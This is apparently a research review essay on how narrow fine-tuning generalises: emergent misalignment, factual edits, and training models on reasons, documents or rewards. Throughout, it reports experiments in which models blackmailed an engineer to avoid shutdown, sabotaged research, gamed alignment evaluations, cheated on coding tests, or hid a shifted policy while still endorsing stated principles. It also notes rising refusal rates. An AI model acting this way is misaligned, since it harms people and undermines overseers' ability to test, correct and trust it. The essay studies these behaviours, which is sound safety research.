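Another explanation concerns the size of the change to the weights. Suppose a medical question activates two internal features, one that all requests for advice share, with strength 3, and one for medicine, with strength 1. Training has to raise the score of a certain kind of answer by 10, and it can adjust one weight for each feature:

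3a + b = 10

The smallest change that achieves this is a = 3 and b = 1, with a length of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. A finance question activates the shared feature but not the medical one, so its score rises by 9, almost as much as the medical question's. Leaving the finance score unchanged would require a = 0 and b = 10, a change more than three times as large.

A model can learn the narrow solution, but ordinary training does not push the model towards it if all the examples are medical. According to Puri and Prakash's summary, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real models. A model could learn to give harmful advice narrowly when a KL penalty discouraged other changes. For the same size of weight change, though, the general solution had a lower training loss and was more robust to disturbance.

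Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct risky financial advice. They varied the learning rate over the course of training, looking for runs that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. On tests with at least 200 questions, no run scored more than about 4 points out of 100 higher on alignment than a run with a higher training loss. Across models and datasets, broad misalignment usually increased as the loss on the narrow data fell.

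This is consistent with the idea that the broad solution is easier to reach, but it is a fairly weak test. Varying the learning rate doesn't penalise changes in behaviour on other subjects, so little in any of the runs discouraged them.

Adding examples from other subjects does create such a penalty. In the small calculation, a finance example that must stay the same would force a to be 0. Graham and colleagues mixed their economics data with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, but this only partly worked. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift, while the right-leaning model still differed significantly from the original on only two of ten subjects. Reversing the damage is easier. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

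### Directions that different prompts share

The calculation assumes that questions on different subjects activate some of the same features. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing how fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity on training prompts and on test prompts. They described the training shifts with 128 main directions. They could reconstruct the test shifts from these directions alone, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9.

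Prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning also shifted in more similar ways. A curve based on this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how well the reconstruction worked in the middle of the network, but only 26% in the last layer. Overlap with random directions explained 3% in the middle of the network. The comparison involved two closely related Qwen models. It concerned internal activity, so it doesn't show that the prompts with the most overlap got the most harmful answers.

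*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on answers that separated the subject of a request from the task. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning to train models on harmful answers for one combination of subject and task at a time, such as medical tutoring or summaries of sports texts. Misalignment spread more strongly to other subjects with the same task than to other tasks on the same subject. It also passed easily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because in both the model tells the user what to do.

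Some prompts also leave more room for a harmful answer. An open question about a risky investment can get plausible bad advice, but it is hard to summarise a passage of mathematics harmfully without writing nonsense. Askin and colleagues had a judge rate how much room each prompt left, based on the prompt alone, and prompts with higher ratings got misaligned answers more often. This could explain some of the differences between questions in Zhang and colleagues' scores.

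### Why factual edits can still stay narrow

The effects of a ROME edit and of training on bad advice both follow similarity inside the model rather than the logic of the subject, which can explain why the first spreads narrowly and the second widely. As the Chrome example showed, a ROME edit changes facts with similar keys but can miss its own logical consequences. Training on bad advice changes how the assistant responds, which is common to almost every request.

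The training sets also differ. A thousand edits from CounterFact have little in common except that they are false, while 208 archaic bird names are all associated with the same period. The model had also already learned to associate a United States of 38 states with the 19th century, so training only had to make that period's answers more likely. Inferring a consequence of an invented fact may require a connection that the model has never learned.

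Some of the contrast between narrow fine-tuning and factual edits also comes from how they are scored. Researchers call a model broadly misaligned if a few per cent of its answers to unrelated questions are malicious. A factual edit would count as a failure if the model got its consequences right in only a few per cent of cases, because ripple tests require a particular right answer.

Results from synthetic documents are harder to explain. Training a model on such documents about factory farming had little influence on its behaviour in practical tasks. One possible reason is that documents teach a model their content, while example answers teach it how the assistant behaves. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. The two datasets also differed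 in who wrote them, so format may not be the only cause.

The bird-name examples still make it hard to separate facts sharply from behaviour. Each is a short question with a short answer, much like a factual edit, and none describes an attitude. A large batch of edits that all restored facts from 1880 might therefore make a model respond as though it were still that period, even if no edit carried over to its own logical consequences. The usual locality tests could record the changed answers as damage to unrelated facts without showing that they had a common cause.

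## Does teaching reasons carry further than teaching preferred answers?

Training on answers that explain why an action is right has sometimes changed a model's behaviour much more than training on answers that only show the right action. The strongest results come from Anthropic, which tested its own models and didn't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of generally better answers. OpenAI got a broad improvement by rewarding good behaviour, without trying to teach reasons. Training on documents about how an AI should behave has had mixed results, and in two studies the effect largely disappeared after further training.

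### Right actions, with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why* describes how the company tried to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to behave this way. The company used three honeypots, scenarios that give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The unethical options were blackmailing someone, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The model's average rate of misaligned behaviour was 22%.

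Anthropic first generated many similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%.

For the next training set, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt when the model wrote its answers. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They then deleted the instructions, so the training data paired the original prompt with a more thoughtful answer. Training on this data reduced the rate to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

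The model refused the bait in both sets, so Anthropic concludes that the reasoning in the answers made the difference. This reasoning is the explanation in the visible answer, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking. The number of examples doesn't explain the result either, since the results were similar when the researchers cut the sets to exactly 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements.

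But the two sets differed in more than their reasons. In one published example from the plain set, the model already explains that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In one from the other set, it discusses its ethical obligations at greater length, but also plans to document the situation openly and raise objections through proper channels. The added instructions asked for honesty and deference as well as careful thought, so the second set may have shown better conduct along with better explanations.

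### Advice for people facing a dilemma

In Anthropic's most efficient training set, users faced dilemmas and asked the AI for advice, and the AI was never the one tempted. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be allowed to disrupt without human approval. The AI explains the risks on both sides, declines to pick a figure, and suggests automating only the measures that are easy to reverse.

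To make this set, Anthropic divided Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, into sections and had a model invent dilemmas related to each. Claude drafted and revised the user's message, then wrote an answer under instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, Claude reread the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution as closely as possible.

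| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for the right action (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers with more ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| The same, with a larger set (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice, without revising the user's messages | 2% |
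| Advice, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

The advice set worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size. Anthropic's summary gives the rate after advice training as zero, but it also describes the last step as a 19-fold improvement, which implies a rate of about 1%.

Without the final rewriting, the advice had almost no effect. This is hard to explain if the model benefits simply from seeing someone reason about ethics, because the unrewritten answers probably contained plenty of ethical reasoning too. They dealt with the same kinds of dilemma, and Claude had written them under instructions to follow the constitution. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the recommendations or the tone, and Anthropic didn't test these separately. Its results are good evidence that the quality of the answers matters, but weaker evidence that better reasons are what made the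 difference.

### When a test stops predicting behaviour elsewhere

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of a developer's test scenarios and in 20% of other tempting situations. If training on scenarios like the tests reduces the first figure to 1% and leaves the second unchanged, the model is no worse than before, but the test no longer predicts how it behaves elsewhere, so the developer has lost a way to find the remaining misbehaviour.

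Anthropic tested its models on honeypots and on an older version of its automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on test-like scenarios reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots but not in this held-out assessment. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 wasn't trained on them, and its misbehaviour rate on the honeypots was 0%. Yet Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the training data caused the gap. Sonnet 4.5 may also have learned to recognise tests. In October 2025, Greenblatt and Pan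 argued that it gamed alignment evaluations and that training on such evaluations seemed to be the cause.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model in which success in training worsens behaviour elsewhere. They put one of two labels, A or B, before identical multiple-choice questions. They then used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small model, to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, and "Bob" did the opposite. The model used each name about half the time.

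The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. Answering as Alice earned more reward, and Alice refused every B question. Training on B questions had the reverse effect. Another version labelled the questions by year. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then on those labelled 2026 improved accuracy on each in turn, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero.

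None of the training compared explanations with bare answers, so these results aren't evidence against teaching reasons. The researchers built the conditional behaviour into the model themselves, and don't claim that ordinary models contain anything so clear-cut. But the same problem could affect training on reasons. If a model already behaves differently in situations it classifies as training, rewarding good explanations there could leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged or make it worse.

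### Teaching principles through documents

Anthropic suspected that Claude misbehaved in the honeypots because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats. The company thought the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction, when it faced an unfamiliar task that involved using tools. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

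The researchers therefore used SDF to teach a model the constitution. Some documents discussed it in the style of blog posts or academic papers, and others were stories about AIs behaving well. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions, and none was specifically about blackmail. Training on both kinds of document reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the figures for Sonnet 4, because they cover only blackmail and the experiment started from a base model with only generic chat training.

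Models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But the models had been trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, so knowing the constitution may not have reduced the blackmail. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests they didn't fully apply the description of Claude to themselves.

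To see whether the gains would last, Anthropic ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller model, after training three of them on the constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth on the honeypots, on questions about the constitution and on a short version of the alignment assessment. The test was fairly gentle, because the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behaviour. Anthropic doesn't claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating is rewarded.

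OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. OpenAI midtrained one model on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which AIs chose the right action in high-stakes situations. It trained a second model on documents in which the AI chose wrongly, and gave a third neither kind. OpenAI then trained all three, which were similar in size to o4-mini, to reason about mathematics and code.

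On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked as expected, with the one trained on good examples first. On most chat tests, the models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests that required tool use, all three had similar average scores.

The documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, but that wasn't enough to improve the model's behaviour in these tests. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Anthropic used a similar number, so other differences seem more likely to matter. OpenAI's documents all described decisions in specific scenarios, while Anthropic's also discussed the principles and portrayed the AI's character. OpenAI also deliberately left out safety training, so no later examples of good behaviour reinforced what the documents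 taught.

### Can documents fill the gaps in later training?

Model Spec Midtraining, a 2026 method, is meant to make later fine-tuning examples generalise further. According to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the model first trains on documents about an AI that follows a written specification. Fine-tuning on one principle from the specification should then help it follow the others. In the medicine example, the documents could explain that warnings exist to prevent harm, so that pairs about painkillers also affect how the model handles sleeping pills.

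Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this idea independently of the large developers, using open models with up to 110 billion parameters. Their models chose ships for trading voyages in a fictional world. The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the version of GLM-4.5-Air trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

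The documents had therefore determined which of two lessons the model drew from ambiguous examples, but this effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In chat, it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

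In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the seven rules. The charter documents raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two from 19% to 53%. In Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The improvement was smaller still when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two rules with descriptions of the same total length. Much of the documents' benefit seems to have come from the examples they contained.

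The effect of the charter documents also depended on the fine-tuning method. They increased charter-following in a third model by 34% with supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8% with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. When the model reasoned before choosing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still took the profitable option. Similarly, the model that defined a publisher as a very tall building still classified publishers as before.

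These results may understate what documents about real ethics can do. The researchers invented the charter so that nothing in pretraining would bear on it, whereas pretraining data already contains a great deal about why honesty matters. Their instruction tuning was also much shorter than a large developer's. Even so, a method that 164 contrary examples can undo would be hard to rely on, since real preference data contains many mistaken labels.

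### Rewarding traits instead of explaining them

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that rewarding good answers, like teaching reasons, can lead to broad improvement. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they generated difficult conversations in twelve domains, such as medicine, law and engineering, to test fifteen traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, and a baseline model was trained on the standard data alone, with the same amount of computation.

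The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment, safety and health, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its scores were statistically significantly better on 30 tests and worse on three. On the 16 tests based on real user conversations, the average gain was 3.6 points, so part of the 9.1-point gain may depend on artificial test scenarios.

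The best evidence of generalisation comes from a model whose 5% consisted only of health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The effects of narrow training on good behaviour spread to other subjects, like emergent misalignment in reverse.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The improvement therefore depended on what was rewarded, not just on exposure to hard ethical situations. The criteria included being open about uncertainty and reasoning, so some answers may have earned reward for including reasons. But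 the study didn't compare answers with and without reasons, and didn't use synthetic documents to teach the traits beforehand.

The gains were also fairly resistant to harmful instructions. When the researchers told both models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models improved by similar amounts when told to act as a careful adviser, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore such instructions.

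After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trained model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while another model's fell by 0.36. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so any large amount of reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

One drawback was that the trained model refused more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. The extra refusals don't explain the whole improvement, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases where neither model refused.

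Like Anthropic, OpenAI assessed its own models, partly with private tests that outsiders can't repeat. OpenAI's 53 tests cover much more ground than Anthropic's three honeypots, but many of the 53 may depend on the same few tendencies, such as honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as part of their hypothesis that alignment depends on a small number of broad traits.

### What this means for preference pairs

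None of these experiments trained a model on preference pairs that differed only in whether the preferred answer gave reasons. Anthropic mostly used SFT and documents. It reports similar effects when it used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but gives no figures. It came closest to testing preference data when it filtered the test-like transcripts with the preference model from its RLHF training. SFT on the selected transcripts reduced misbehaviour even less than SFT on the set that brought it down to 15%. Anthropic believes the preference model didn't judge this kind of situation well. If so, preference training with that preference model would probably have favoured the wrong answers too.

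Liu and colleagues used preference pairs but did not compare teaching reasons with teaching answers. They took 49 values from Anthropic's constitution and used DPO to train four open models on each value separately, with 4,000 pairs per value. They also trained models on single values with SFT. They measured how far each model moved towards 66 values in scenarios where two values conflicted. If a model acted on a value in 40% of the relevant scenarios before training and 70% afterwards, it had closed half the gap to 100% and scored 0.5.

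Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how much training a model on one would affect the other (correlation 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values predicted it better (0.45). A developer therefore can't tell from the wording of a principle which other behaviours will change when a model learns it from preference pairs.

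Adding reasons to the preferred answers could help, but DPO could also reinforce the extra length or more considerate tone of those answers. If both answers in a pair refuse to blackmail someone and only the preferred one explains why, training could even make the model less likely to refuse. Razin and colleagues found this effect with pairs of similar refusals. Pairing a reasoned refusal with an answer that goes along with the blackmail would reduce that risk, but the model could then satisfy the training objective by learning to refuse without learning anything from the reasons.
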